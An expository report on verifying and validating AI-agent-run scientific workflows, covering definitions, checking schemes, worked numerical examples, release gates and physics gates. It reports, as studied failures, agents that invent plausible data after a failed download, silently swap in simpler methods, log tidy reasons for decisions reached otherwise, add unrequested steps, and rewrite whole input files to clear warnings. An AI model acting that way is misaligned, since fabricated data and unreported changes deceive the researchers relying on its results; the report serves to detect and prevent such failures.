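# Verification and Validation in Autonomous Scientific Workflows

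## What verification and validation mean when an AI agent runs the research

Scientists and engineers verify and validate technical work before they rely on it. Verification means checking that the work was built and carried out as specified. Validation means checking that the result matches physical reality closely enough for its intended use. Both practices developed for software and computer simulation, where a person chose the method, set the inputs and read the output. AI systems now make some of those choices in physics, chemistry, materials science and biology, so verification and validation have to cover the choices too.

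An agentic workflow is a sequence of research steps in which an AI system chooses and carries out actions with software tools or instruments. This system, called an agent, is usually a large language model that can call other programs. A conventional workflow engine instead runs a pipeline that people fixed in advance. Pham and Hy (2026) point out in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* that such an engine can correctly execute a pipeline that does not suit the problem. An agent may also choose the unsuitable pipeline itself. A self-driving laboratory is one where software chooses the experiments, robots perform them, and the results guide the next choice.

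### One pass through a workflow

Suppose a chemist asks an agent to find the melting point of a new organic compound, a powder, to within 1 °C. The agent plans how much powder to load, how fast to heat it, how many repeats to make, and which correction to apply to the thermometer. It then executes the plan by sending commands to a robot, which loads the powder and starts the heater. Sensors measure the temperature and the heat the sample absorbs as it melts. An analysis program finds the temperature at which melting begins and applies the correction. The agent then reports a number, say 134 °C, and perhaps proposes the next experiment.

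*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a community roadmap issued by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States in July 2026, describes the same pass as a closed loop that runs from design to execution on instruments, data capture, and then analysis and checking. Few systems covered the whole loop then, and the ones that reasoned most independently still relied on people to run the physical experiments.

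A workflow's run record and release gates matter to anyone who has to judge it afterwards. The run record is the stored plan, tool calls, data, model versions, approvals and outcomes that produced a result. A release gate is a check that an output must pass before the workflow hands it on or reports it. *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) describes a small system that has both and sets up particle-collider simulations from plain-language requests. A language model interprets the request. Ordinary code then restores the quantities it can recognise in the user's own words, such as the collider energy, and checks the set-up. It builds the commands and shows them to the user, who must approve them before anything runs. After the run, the code looks for the output files the user requested. The run record holds the interpreted workflow, any repairs, the approval decision, the exact commands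 and the outputs.

### The two definitions and their history

In the Oak Ridge roadmap, verification concerns "whether a workflow was built and executed correctly", and validation concerns "whether its result corresponds to physical reality". Ferreira da Silva and colleagues call validation the harder problem in the physical sciences, because only measurement can settle it. For high-consequence actions, whose failure would be dangerous, costly or hard to reverse, they also want a check against measurements the agent does not control.

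The terms come from software engineering, where verification is usually taught as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" A team that writes flawless payroll software for a client who needed stock control can answer yes only to the first. The usual reference is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. Its formal definitions, as reproduced in lecture slides from UC Irvine, are narrower than these questions because they mention nothing outside the requirements. Verification means checking that the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements from the phase before, and validation means evaluating the finished software "to ensure compliance with software requirements".

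The engineering society IEEE published formal definitions of verification and validation in 1984, and the American Nuclear Society and the international standards body ISO adopted them. Oberkampf and Trucano (2007) report in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* that, after years of debate, the US defence and fluid-dynamics communities found these definitions confusing and of little use, partly because they did not address the comparison of computed results with the real world. The US Department of Defense then wrote new definitions, which the American societies for aeronautics and mechanical engineering followed closely. They define validation as finding out how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use.

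Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, credits Boehm and Blottner with the short definitions that simulation engineers still use. Verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". His example is a program that treats air as incompressible. Even if it solves its equations perfectly, it will give the wrong answer for a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound. This is called model error, the part of a wrong prediction that comes from the model's assumptions rather than from bugs, numerical error or wrong inputs.

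Roache also insists that nobody can validate a code itself, only a calculation or a range of calculations made with it. The same applies to agents. If an agent has reported correct melting points for fifty stable organic solids, we have some reason to trust its result for another, but much less reason to trust its result for a compound that decomposes on heating.

In a widely quoted paper, Oreskes and colleagues concluded that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Roache rejects this, arguing that it relies on the everyday meaning of the words and leaves out error tolerance and range of applicability. The objection from Oreskes and colleagues seems right if validation means proving that a model is true. It has little force against the more modest claim that a prediction falls within a stated tolerance over a stated range of conditions, which is all the engineering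 definitions require.

Metrology, the science of measurement, uses the words differently. Its reference work, the International Vocabulary of Metrology from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines verification as providing objective evidence that an item "fulfils specified requirements" (entry *2.44 verification*). The item may be a material or a measuring system, so verification can itself involve laboratory work, such as confirming that a reference material is homogeneous down to portions of 10 mg. Validation is "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use" (entry *2.45 validation*). For example, a laboratory with a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water may also validate it for human serum.

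Validation in metrology is therefore a kind of verification, and in the serum example its object is a method. It need not involve a new experiment. The entry *validation* from IUPAC, the international chemistry union, allows evidence from alternative calculations or document review, under real or simulated conditions of use. The difference matters in practice because NIST's lexicon entry *Validation* gives the metrological wording under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. When a laboratory report mentions a "validated method", the validation applies to the method, and the particular result may still be wrong.

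From here on, this report uses "verification" and "validation" as the Oak Ridge roadmap does, with meanings close to those in simulation engineering. Calibration is a separate activity, which means adjusting a model or an instrument to agree with known data. Rider (2009), in *A Rogue's Gallery of V&V Practice*, lists it alongside the other two as the tuning of parameters. Data used for calibration cannot then validate the same model or instrument, because the adjustment produced the agreement.

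### Three recent schemes, sorted by what they check

Groups that build or survey scientific agents have divided verification and validation into finer levels. Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026), in *El Agente Gráfico*, distinguish three levels for a system that runs chemistry calculations. Singh and Vempati distinguish five for HEPLocalAgent. Pham and Hy grade bioinformatics systems on five cumulative stages, from V0 to V4, where V0 covers explanations or plans not shown to execute reliably. These schemes use labels inconsistently. "Validity" sometimes means only that a file is well formed, and the V-stages are all called validation although the lower ones concern execution. The table sorts the levels by what each one checks.

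| What the check covers | El Agente Gráfico | HEPLocalAgent | Bioinformatics stages | Term used here | Contact with the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the data and commands | Structural validity | Schema validity | None | Verification | None |
| Plan against request | No separate level | Intent grounding; workflow validity | None | Verification | None |
| Execution and its trace | Procedural verifiability | Runtime verification | V1 demonstrated execution; V2 replayable computation | Verification | With the apparatus, if there is one |
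| Scientific merit, on existing evidence | Scientific validity | Scientific validation | V3 scientifically evaluated computation | Validation only if the evidence includes suitable measurements | Through earlier measurements |
| Scientific merit, by a new test | Scientific validity | Scientific validation | V4 prospective empirical evaluation | Validation | New measurement |

Checks of form take the least effort. A schema is a formal description of the fields that a piece of data must contain. A program can test an agent's output against it, and the test requires no knowledge of chemistry. In the melting-point run, such a check would reject a heating rate with no unit but accept one that was ten times too fast.

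Comparing the plan with the request takes more care, and only Singh and Vempati give it separate levels. Intent grounding covers whether the model keeps the user's explicit choices, such as the energy and the number of simulated collisions, when it interprets the request. Workflow validity covers whether the resulting set-up is supported and consistent. They tested the system on 96 requests designed to be problematic, and 57 reached the approval stage after the system had dropped part of the request, filled it in with a default or reinterpreted it. This shows that a well-formed, runnable workflow can answer a different request from the one the user made. Because the requests were designed to be problematic, the figure doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

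The third row concerns what actually ran. For V2, Pham and Hy require that an informed user be able to replay the computation from its inputs, parameters, dependencies, intermediate files and traces. They count this as a stage of validation, but under the roadmap's definitions it belongs to verification, because a replay from the same inputs repeats any wrong assumption. Pham and Hy themselves warn that a replayable workflow may apply an inappropriate method. In a self-driving laboratory, verification at this level needs sensors. A balance can confirm that the robot loaded 5 mg of powder, but not that the compound melts at 134 °C.

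Neither of the two software systems covers anything above this line. Singh and Vempati place scientific validation outside the scope of their program, and Bai and colleagues leave scientific validity to domain knowledge and empirical evidence. Both levels are somewhat wider than validation in the roadmap's sense because they include whether the work addresses the research question.

The V-stages are more useful here because they separate existing evidence from new tests. V3 evidence can include benchmarks, statistical diagnostics, robustness tests, expert assessment under a protocol, and external or archived datasets. Some of this evidence involves no measurement of the thing being studied. Robustness tests, for example, show how much an answer changes when the settings change, and a wrong answer can be very stable. Archived measurements can support validation as long as nobody used them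 to train or tune the system.

V4 requires a new empirical test of something the agent produced, such as a binding assay on a protein it designed. Pham and Hy found that only seven of the 109 systems they mapped had reached V4, while most were at V3. The stages are cumulative, so a system whose published computation nobody could replay does not reach V4 even if it has had a laboratory test. The seven therefore met the requirements of every stage, and other systems may also have had some laboratory test. V4 covers only the claim tested. For example, confirming the structure of a designed peptide does not establish that it binds to its target.

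Whether a check counts as verification or validation also depends on the specification. Bai and colleagues had coding agents build a workflow that reads papers on metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. The workflow finds the deposited structure file for each material, calculates the surface area and compares it with the published value. A well-formed file can go through every step and yield a surface area even if it describes the wrong material. The agent running on El Agente Gráfico found swapped files during development and wrote a check that each file matched its paper. On three papers held back for testing, the check caught another mix-up, which a second agent, Claude Code, missed.

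If the specification includes the check, software can catch this fault as a routine verification failure, without any new measurement. Otherwise, the run finishes without reporting an error and produces a scientifically meaningless number. Because a run can fully meet an inadequate specification, the metrologists' phrase about requirements "adequate for an intended use" is helpful even for people who do not adopt their definitions.

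### One melting point, four outcomes

The chemist's powder shows how the two checks combine. Suppose the pure, dry compound melts at 134 °C. Calibration has shown that the thermometer reads 3 °C too high, and the specification requires the analysis program to subtract 3 °C. In a faulty run, the program skips the subtraction. Separately, the powder may be damp with solvent left over from its synthesis, which in this example lowers its melting point by 3 °C. The specification has no drying step because its author assumed the powder would be dry.

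| Execution | Powder | Thermometer reading | Reported melting point | Reported value against 134 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Dry | 137 °C | 134 °C | True |
| Correct | Damp | 134 °C | 131 °C | False |
| Faulty, no correction | Dry | 137 °C | 137 °C | False |
| Faulty, no correction | Damp | 134 °C | 134 °C | True by luck |

When the powder is damp but every step in the run record matches the specification, verification finds nothing wrong, even though the measured melting point is 3 °C too low. Repeating the run with powder from the same damp batch gives 131 °C again. This is a common-cause error, a single fault that makes both a result and its check wrong in the same way. The chemist needs an independent measurement, one that the agent does not control and that does not share the result's main sources of error. For example, a colleague could dry a fresh portion and melt it in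 another instrument. If the specification had required drying and the robot had skipped it, the same 131 °C would count as a failure of execution.

If the powder is dry but the agent skips the correction, a reviewer can find the fault without knowing the true melting point, because the run record contains no subtraction. An independent measurement would show that something was wrong, but not which step to repair.

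In the lucky run, the two errors cancel, so the agent reports 134 °C and an independent measurement on dry powder agrees. Oberkampf and Trucano describe the same danger in simulation, where programming errors, weak algorithms and numerical inaccuracies may cancel and give the illusion of agreement with experiment. They advise completing verification before comparing results with experiment, so that good or bad agreement does not bias the judgement of the numerical work. If the chemist accepts the workflow only because the numbers match, and the next powder is dry, the agent will report a melting point 3 °C too high.

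## Checking that the workflow was built and executed correctly

A reviewer verifies a workflow against its specification, problems with known answers and the run record. The table sets out the steps in order.

| Step | Main choice | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the plan with the request | Who fixes the specification, and when | A changed unit or quantity; a missing or extra step |
| Test the code on known answers | An exact solution, or grid refinement alone | An error that does not shrink at the expected rate |
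| Check the physical steps | Which sensors and control samples to use | A wrong mass; a signal from an empty sample; a known sample that reads wrong |
| Keep a run record and measure variation | Replay the log, rerun the agent or repeat the experiment | A number nobody can trace; runs that disagree |
| Set release gates | Which checks block release | An output released after a failed or missing check |

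### Compare the plan with the request

This comparison needs a fixed specification, so the user and the agent should settle it before the run. *The Socratic Scientist* describes a system for long molecular simulations that asks the user for the parameters, checks that the method applies, and agrees on the success criteria before any computation starts. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, also fix the target, units, tolerances and budget in advance, and no part of their system may change the target or a tolerance afterwards. Without such a rule, an agent could pass a failed check by relaxing it.

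Tests of AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, show which errors to look for. The system turns a plain-language description of an experiment into instructions for the Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses chemicals into arrays of vials. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (*AutoLabs*, 2026) wrote reference procedures for five experiments, from eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol to timed reactions across several plates. They then ran 20 configurations of the system ten times each, varying the number of agents, the language model, the calculation tools and the self-checks.

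The researchers scored steps and amounts separately. For steps they used the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the agent generates every reference step and no others. For amounts they compared the quantity of each chemical in each vial with the reference:

normalised error = √(mean of (generated − correct)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

Several agents running on a reasoning model, with tools and a checklist for reviewing their own work, had the lowest error in amounts, about 0.03. The single-agent version had the highest F1 score, about 0.87. Agents on the older model without reasoning training often listed the right steps with the wrong amounts, so a reviewer who checks only the steps can miss serious errors.

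One experiment required battery electrolytes with up to 1% ethylene carbonate. The robot had to add it from a stock solution that was 1% ethylene carbonate, but the non-reasoning models treated the stock as pure. A 500 µL sample at 0.6% needs 3 µL of ethylene carbonate, which takes 300 µL of stock. An agent that adds 3 µL of stock delivers a hundredth of the intended amount, even though the chemical, the unit and the order of steps are correct.

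Calculation tools do not remove this danger. AutoLabs had a function that calculated the concentration of a percentage solution from its name. The function worked correctly, but an agent gave it "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia".

The agents tended to omit steps that the request did not mention. They left out cooling back to 25 °C about half the time when the description did not mention it, but almost always included it when it did. Omissions are also hard to spot because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to check. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about automated checkers that read only the finished output. The system it describes compares the output with a list of what the next stage needs and returns whatever is missing. A human reviewer can do the same by listing the required quantities, temperatures and times before opening the plan.

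Some differences from a reference are harmless. In AutoLabs' third experiment, water and ammonia came first in the reference, but the agents added them last. Both orders were valid, and reordering the reference raised the average rank correlation between the sequences from 0.61 to 0.93.

Requests also leave some choices to the system. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, built a system that sets up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. It logs every default that its fixed rules supply, with the reason, but it doesn't log the values that the language model filled in, which a reviewer has most reason to question.

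### Test the code on problems with known answers

Agents often write analysis code to be run once, so no earlier user has found its bugs. Testing the code requires a problem whose answer is known independently of it.

Testers can check code that solves differential equations against a known answer by using the method of manufactured solutions. They choose the answer first, put it into the equation, and calculate the input that would produce it.

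For example, the steady temperature u(x) along a heated rod of length 1 whose ends stay at zero satisfies −u″(x) = f(x) in suitable units, where f(x) is the heat supplied at each point. The tester chooses u(x) = sin(πx) and differentiates twice to get f(x) = π² sin(πx). Given this f and the end temperatures, the code should return sin(πx), which equals 1 at the midpoint. The test only checks whether the code solves its equation, so the chosen u(x) doesn't have to describe a real rod.

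The code will not return exactly 1, because it calculates temperatures only at the points of a grid. The standard method for this equation is second order, meaning its error shrinks with the square of the grid spacing. Halving the spacing should therefore cut the error to about a quarter. The table compares a correct program with one whose bug makes the heat supply 2% too small.

| Intervals along the rod | Midpoint, correct program | Midpoint, faulty program |
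|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0530 | 1.0320 |
| 8 | 1.0130 | 0.9927 |
| 16 | 1.0032 | 0.9832 |
| Limit of very fine grids | 1.0000 | 0.9800 |

The correct program's error falls from 0.0530 to 0.0130 to 0.0032, as it should. The faulty program settles on 0.98. With 8 intervals, the faulty program comes closer to the right answer than the correct one does, so a test on that grid alone could have missed the bug.

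In ordinary use there is no exact answer to compare with, but grid refinement still gives an estimate of the numerical error. Suppose a simulation returns 0.9600, 0.9900 and 0.9975 on three grids, each twice as fine as the one before. If the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the grid spacing and p is the order, each refinement divides the error by 2ᵖ. The changes between successive results shrink by the same factor:

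2ᵖ = (0.9900 − 0.9600) / (0.9975 − 0.9900) = 0.0300 / 0.0075 = 4, so p = 2

The last change then gives an estimate of the error that remains on the finest grid:

extrapolated value = 0.9975 + 0.0075 / (2² − 1) = 0.9975 + 0.0025 = 1.0000

An observed order of accuracy well below the theoretical one means either that the grids are too coarse for the formula or that the code has a fault, perhaps at a boundary. If the results oscillate instead of converging as the grid is refined, the formula does not apply.

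Refinement alone would not expose the 2% bug, because the faulty program also has an observed order of about 2 and its results extrapolate to 0.98. Only comparison with the manufactured solution shows that 0.98 is wrong. The tester should therefore use an exact solution to look for bugs, and refinement to find out how fine a grid the real problem needs.

Taverniers and colleagues tested their simulator on Terzaghi consolidation, a problem with an exact solution in which a water-filled porous layer slowly settles under a load. They refined the grid and the time step separately. With 80 cells and steps of at most 0.0625 seconds, the largest errors were 0.334% for pressure and 1.070% for displacement. This verifies only one single-fluid configuration, and no agent took part. The researchers had not yet shown that the results converge for their harder cases, which include faults and carbon dioxide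 moving through brine.

Other problems have a formula for part of the answer. Acharya and colleagues used a standard epidemic model in one of their test workflows and checked its outputs against formulas instead of solving the differential equations a second time. For example, if each case at first infects two others and almost everyone is susceptible, the share z of people eventually infected satisfies z = 1 − e^(−2z), which gives about 0.80. A program that returns 0.75 has a fault, even if its log shows a successful run.

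Published results from another simulation are a weaker reference because they may also contain errors. Taverniers and colleagues reran an input file written by experts for a carbon dioxide storage benchmark and compared seven quantities with the official submission from the same simulator. One agreed to within 1.6%, and the other six differed by 50% to 168%. Differences this large need an explanation, but a reviewer cannot tell from them which set of numbers is wrong.

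### Check that the physical steps happened as commanded

A robot's log may record that it dispensed 10 mL when the robot only sent the command to do so. If the needle drew air, the log will look the same. Verifying a physical step therefore requires a sensor separate from the device that performed it.

A balance can do much of this checking. Methanol has a density of about 0.79 g/mL, so a vial should gain about 7.9 g when the robot adds 10 mL. If it gains 7.1 g, roughly 1 mL is missing. The robot has to weigh the vial after each addition, because a single weighing at the end could not reveal that a small amount of solid was missing. AutoLabs' calibration samples, for example, contain as little as 5 mg of naphthalene in 10 mL, and a 5% error in the methanol volume would weigh almost 80 times as much as the naphthalene.

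*AgentChemist* (2026) describes a robotic platform that builds monitoring into the procedure. The platform treats an experiment as a set of defined states and adapts as the reaction moves from one to the next. Its developers tested it on titration and weighing solids, and it ran for up to eight hours without human intervention.

Even if every vial contains the correct amounts, results will be recorded against the wrong samples if vials are swapped. The robot can confirm a vial's identity at each station by scanning its barcode, but a barcode on the plate does not show which way round the plate sits. One way to check the orientation is to put a recognisable sample in only one corner. If its signal appears in the opposite corner, the plate is backwards and every result is matched to the wrong vial.

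Laboratories also run samples whose results they can predict. A blank contains everything except the substance of interest, so a signal from it points to contamination or residue from the previous sample. A known sample has an established value for the property being measured. In the melting-point workflow, the chemist could include dry benzoic acid, which melts at about 122 °C. The thermometer reads 3 °C too high, so it should show 125 °C and the analysis program should report 122 °C. If the program reports 125 °C, it did not apply the correction.

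The check with benzoic acid would have exposed the run that came out right only because the errors from the skipped correction and the damp powder cancelled out. It would not have shown that the powder was damp, because the benzoic acid was dry. The known sample must also differ from the one used to calibrate the thermometer, or the check will show only that the calibration adjustment is still in place.

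Simulating a workflow before running it can catch some faults before they waste any material. Software runs the commands on a model of the robot and stops if an arm would hit a rack or a vial would overflow. Simulated runs are also easier to repeat. *ChemWorld* (2026), which presents simulated chemistry environments for agents, notes that samples, instrument access and turnaround time limit how often a physical laboratory can repeat a run under strictly matched conditions. However, a simulation will miss a blocked needle or a mislabelled bottle, because its model of the laboratory does not include them.

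According to R&D World, a trade magazine, the final version of AutoLabs produced instruction files that loaded every time for four of the five experiments, with occasional problems on the fifth. The physical robot fully executed only two of the five. PNNL's scores for steps and amounts therefore mostly describe written procedures, and are much stronger evidence about planning than about what ends up in the vials.

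### Keep a record that permits replay, and measure variation

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that others should be able to reproduce the run, not just its result. Besides the plan, tool calls and approvals, they want the record to include each model's settings, the sources it retrieved, the context in its prompt, and the computing hardware and software. These details matter because a model provider may change or withdraw a model long before anyone questions the result.

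A replay feeds the recorded model responses back into the workflow and checks that everything else comes out the same. A rerun queries the model again, so its decisions may change. Acharya and colleagues replayed all 540 of their runs that used a language model and obtained identical files. When they repeatedly sent the model the same prompts with its randomness setting at zero, its decisions stayed the same but its wording varied, so keeping only the prompts does not guarantee that a laboratory can recover the original run.

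A replayable record can still have gaps. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) identifies two. The agent may log a tidy reason for a decision it reached another way, and steps outside the monitored system, such as manual edits, leave no trace. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) adds that standard provenance records, which trace an output back to the data and activities behind it, show what ran but not why the research claim is correct. The system from Taverniers and colleagues keeps its requests, inputs, repairs and reports but does not link each input value to its origin. A reviewer who finds the wrong rock permeability in the file may not be able to tell whether it came from the user, a template or the language model.

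Even so, a log of every action can help reveal some faults that don't show in a finished report. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* describes a control system, or harness, built around a scientific coding agent, and names three recurring faults. An agent may read the documentation and then ignore it in the code, invent plausible data when an outside source returns an error, or swap in a simpler method without reporting the change. The last two should be visible in a complete log, for example as a failed download followed by a full table of data, or as a method in the code that differs from the one in the report.

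The person or program that inspects the record should not be able to alter it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives its audit agents read-only access to the research files and a separate directory for their own work. The agents can trace a finding back through the saved stages, and nobody can mistake their scripts for the original ones.

Measuring variation requires deciding what should stay the same. In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) gave an agent a common genetics task, variant calling, which finds where DNA samples differ from a reference genome. The agent wrote and ran its own workflow 21 times. Nineteen runs produced a usable list of variants, and 18 of those lists exactly matched the output of a workflow written by experts.

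The workflows had between 3 and 11 steps, with ten different layouts of step names. Comparing code or file names would have flagged most of them as different, so Sochat and Milroy found each final file by its contents, converted the variants to a common format and compared those.

In the run that disagreed, the agent had added an unrequested quality filter, which removed 230 variants that were in the reference list, about a third of the total. The list before the filter matched the reference exactly, which isolated the fault to that step. Comparing the plan with the request would also have revealed the extra step.

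The 18 matches do not prove that the variants are real, because the reference came from another workflow run on the same data. They also cover only one model and one small pipeline. Small samples can miss rare failures. In one test by Taverniers and colleagues, all 20 attempts passed, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extended down to 83.9%.

In a self-driving laboratory, the chemist should measure variation in stages. Replaying the analysis on the same data tests whether the software gives the same result. Letting the agent plan again shows how much its choices vary, and melting a fresh portion of powder adds the variation of the apparatus and the sample. If the chemist measures only how much the final number varies, they can't tell what to repair.

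### Decide what the workflow may release

Someone has to decide what happens when a check fails or cannot run. Acharya and colleagues tested several ways to handle this in two workflows, one that summarised a published table and the epidemic simulation. Each workflow had a shared first step followed by two branches, and each branch produced one result. The researchers prepared 60 test cases, most with planted faults such as an outdated input or an error in the shared step, and compared the released results with answers that the workflow could not see.

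| Release policy | Valid results delivered, of 120 | Invalid results released | Mean cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all checks; stop everything at the first failure | 48 | 0 | 13.00 |
| Run all checks; stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | 15.50 |
| Fixed rules with repair; extra checks only after a warning sign | 83 | 37 | 11.07 |
| Same rules; extra checks on every result | 112 | 0 | 25.17 |
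| Same rules; extra checks at random | 101 | 3 | 21.76 |
| Extra checks and release decided by estimated risk | 100 | 0 | 19.65 |

The policy that released 37 invalid results had a rule to order extra checks when a mandatory check came within half of its tolerance. This never happened because the planted errors did not affect the quantities that the mandatory checks measured. Thirty of the 37 came from silent errors in one branch or faults in the shared step. The run record showed which version each step had used, so the system recomputed the results with outdated inputs, and all of them came out correct.

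The last policy estimates the probability p that a result is invalid and releases the result only if p is below a threshold. The threshold depends on two costs, which Acharya and colleagues set at 30 for withholding a result and an added 150 for releasing an invalid one. Releasing a result has an expected cost of (150 + 30)p, which is less than the cost of withholding it when p is below 30/180, or one sixth. If the added cost of an invalid release were 50 times the cost of withholding, the threshold would drop to 1/51, about 2%.

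This policy used 31% fewer extra checks than checking everything, but it delivered fewer valid results. It is unclear whether it chose its checks better than chance, since random checking at the same volume released only three invalid results. A version of the risk model that did not use evidence from earlier steps also released no invalid results, partly because it withheld every fault-free result in the published-table workflow. A laboratory should therefore count the valid results a policy withholds as well as the invalid ones it releases.

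The study used artificial faults, so the figure of 37 in 120 does not estimate how often real workflows fail. The researchers also added the policies that checked everything or checked at random after seeing the first results. The comparison still supports running every available check on every result by default in a new workflow, until there is enough evidence to drop some. According to Acharya and colleagues, ControlA, an earlier framework, lists detection, containment, recovery and provenance as requirements for reliable agentic science. Their own study measures what such components contribute.

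### What a physics gate can rule out

A physics gate is a release gate that tests whether a computed result obeys physical laws. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want such constraints to act as hard boundaries and not as preferences that an agent may trade away. In the carbon dioxide simulations, one check is conservation of mass. If nothing can leave the simulated rock, then

mass stored at the end − mass stored at the start = mass injected

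A result that violates this equation is impossible, so the gate can reject it without field data. In Taverniers and colleagues' system, a warning or missing value also blocks acceptance, so a check that could not run never counts as a pass.

However, the equation compares two numbers from the same simulation, so it cannot show whether the simulation matches the request. One request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then monitor the site until day 3,650. During development, the system generated input files that used 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop injecting at day 1,460. The mass check still passed because the stored mass rose by exactly the amount injected. At 10 kg per second until day 3,650, the simulation would inject 12.5 times the requested amount. The researchers added a check that catches this error by comparing the injection rate and stopping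 time with the request.

Correcting the rate makes the simulation match the request, but it doesn't compare the simulation with the real rock. In another run, the stored carbon dioxide came within 0.378 kg of the requested 60 million kg. This shows that the simulation tracked mass accurately, but it would do so just as well if its permeability were wrong. Only a comparison with measured data can test whether the permeability is right and whether the real rock might leak.

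Taverniers and colleagues also planted seven faults in an input file and switched off the checks that normally run before the simulation. Five faults stopped the run or failed the physics gate, and two went undetected. One was a negative density for the solid rock, which passed because the density check after the run covers only the fluid. The other gave the sealing layer the permeability of the storage layer, a value that is possible for a rock and wrong only for that layer.

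In a further test, they made the first time step a thousand times longer and turned off a feature that steadies the solver. The result passed every physics check but contained the kind of numerical error that refinement is meant to find, differing from the original run by up to 8.57% when the limit was 1%.

Physics gates work best together with fixed code that builds the inputs. Taverniers and colleagues compared four set-ups on two flow problems, with 20 attempts per set-up. A language model working alone produced a well-formed input file in 5 of 20 attempts. With documentation and examples it did so every time, but none of the resulting simulations passed all the checks. Adding code to repair the file's structure made no difference. When further code also calculated the starting conditions and well settings, all 20 simulations passed. The researchers had developed that code on the same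 two problems, so the result may not hold for new ones.

A failed gate usually leads to a repair, and the repair needs checking too. During development, the language model rewrote a whole input file to remove some warnings. It also removed the event that drove the solver, so the program exited without taking a time step. The researchers then restricted the model to small local edits and added a check that the rest of the file stayed intact. Under these limits, it corrected three planted faults with one edit each and left two fault-free files unchanged.

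### What a model can catch in its own work

Many systems have a language model review its own output before release. AutoLabs uses both guided and unguided checks. In a guided check, the model answers specific questions, such as whether each chemical addition has its own step. In an unguided check, it looks for any mistakes and revises the procedure until it reports none, up to five times. Panapitiya and colleagues found that guided checks improved the list of steps. Unguided checks cut the error in chemical amounts by 37% for a single agent without reasoning training, and by more than half for the other configurations, but added unnecessary water steps. The unguided checks always ran on a reasoning model, so part of that gain probably came from using a better model.

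Self-checks help when the model has the right information but has failed to use it. Panapitiya told R&D World that a model tends to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grows. A second pass with a checklist restates those instructions, so the model can correct a wrong unit or a missing delay.

The same check is much less useful when information is missing or the model misreads it. AutoLabs' instructions left out details such as the suitable range of shaker speeds, and the agents kept omitting those settings. A model that treats a 1% stock solution as pure may well repeat the mistake when it reviews the plan, which would be a common-cause error. Explicit instructions do not always help, as the reasoning agents kept splitting water additions into several steps although both the original instructions and the self-checks prohibited this. A model that reads only the written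 procedure also cannot detect that a needle drew air.

Separating the reviewer from the author removes some of the overlap between them. The system in *From Trajectories to Evidence* runs its checkers in separate contexts, so they do not see the author's conversation. The *Audit-Grade Harness* also lets users assign the review to a different model. Two models may still make the same mistake, particularly if they were trained on similar text, and both will miss a fact that neither is given.

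The release-gate study gives little guidance on whether a reviewing model helps find faults. Its language models brought no measurable benefit, but they mainly chose repairs. The reviewing model received only results with no unresolved issues, was instructed to approve such results, and approved all of them. A fair test would give a reviewing model results with planted faults that the other checks had missed.

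Human reviewers also miss errors. The engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved most of the procedures but overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unnecessary delay. People easily miss such details while concentrating on the chemistry. A short program can check them every time, for instance by rejecting any procedure that heats a plate without setting a stirring rate. The engineer can then judge whether the experiment makes sense.

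## Why a correct run can still give a wrong result, and why this is harder to catch in the physical sciences

An agent's program can finish without an error and still produce a wrong number. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) studied how this happens in CMBAgent, an open-source system whose language-model agents write and run astrophysics code. Fourteen of the study's eighteen tasks were calculations with CAMB, a standard program that predicts the statistics of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The other four required the agent to estimate physical quantities from real observations.

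Rawat and Flek compared three set-ups on the CAMB tasks, running each one ten times per task. They checked the parameters in the agent's code and the curve it produced against a reference solution. The final score is the product of the two results and ranges from 0 to 1. Any attempt that produced no usable output scored 0.

| Set-up | Attempts with usable output | Final score | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
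| GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, alone | 9% | About 0 | The code did not work |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 | Acceptable parameters but a wrong curve, in about 47% of attempts |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 96% | 0.85 | Wrong output on two tasks |

Even with the documentation, CMBAgent failed two tasks almost every time. In one, most attempts left out a setting that controls how CAMB scales its output, so the curve was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent correctly calculated a quantity at each angular scale on the sky but then averaged the values into a single number. The code ran in both cases, and only the comparison with the reference revealed the error.

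The four research problems had no reference output, so Rawat and Flek compared the agent's estimates with published values. One problem used the brightness of exploding stars (supernovae) to study the expansion of the universe. The four completed runs gave an average dark energy share of 0.722, very close to the published 0.720 ± 0.020. They also gave a value for the Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion, which these data cannot determine unless someone independently measures the distance to some of the supernovae. No run reported this problem, and according to Rawat and Flek, the agent's estimate only reflected the range it had allowed at the start, from 50 to 90.

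Rawat and Flek count this estimate as a departure from the task, but the user's request, as printed in their appendix, was to fit both quantities. By that wording, the agent did as requested, so comparing its plan with the request would have revealed no problem.

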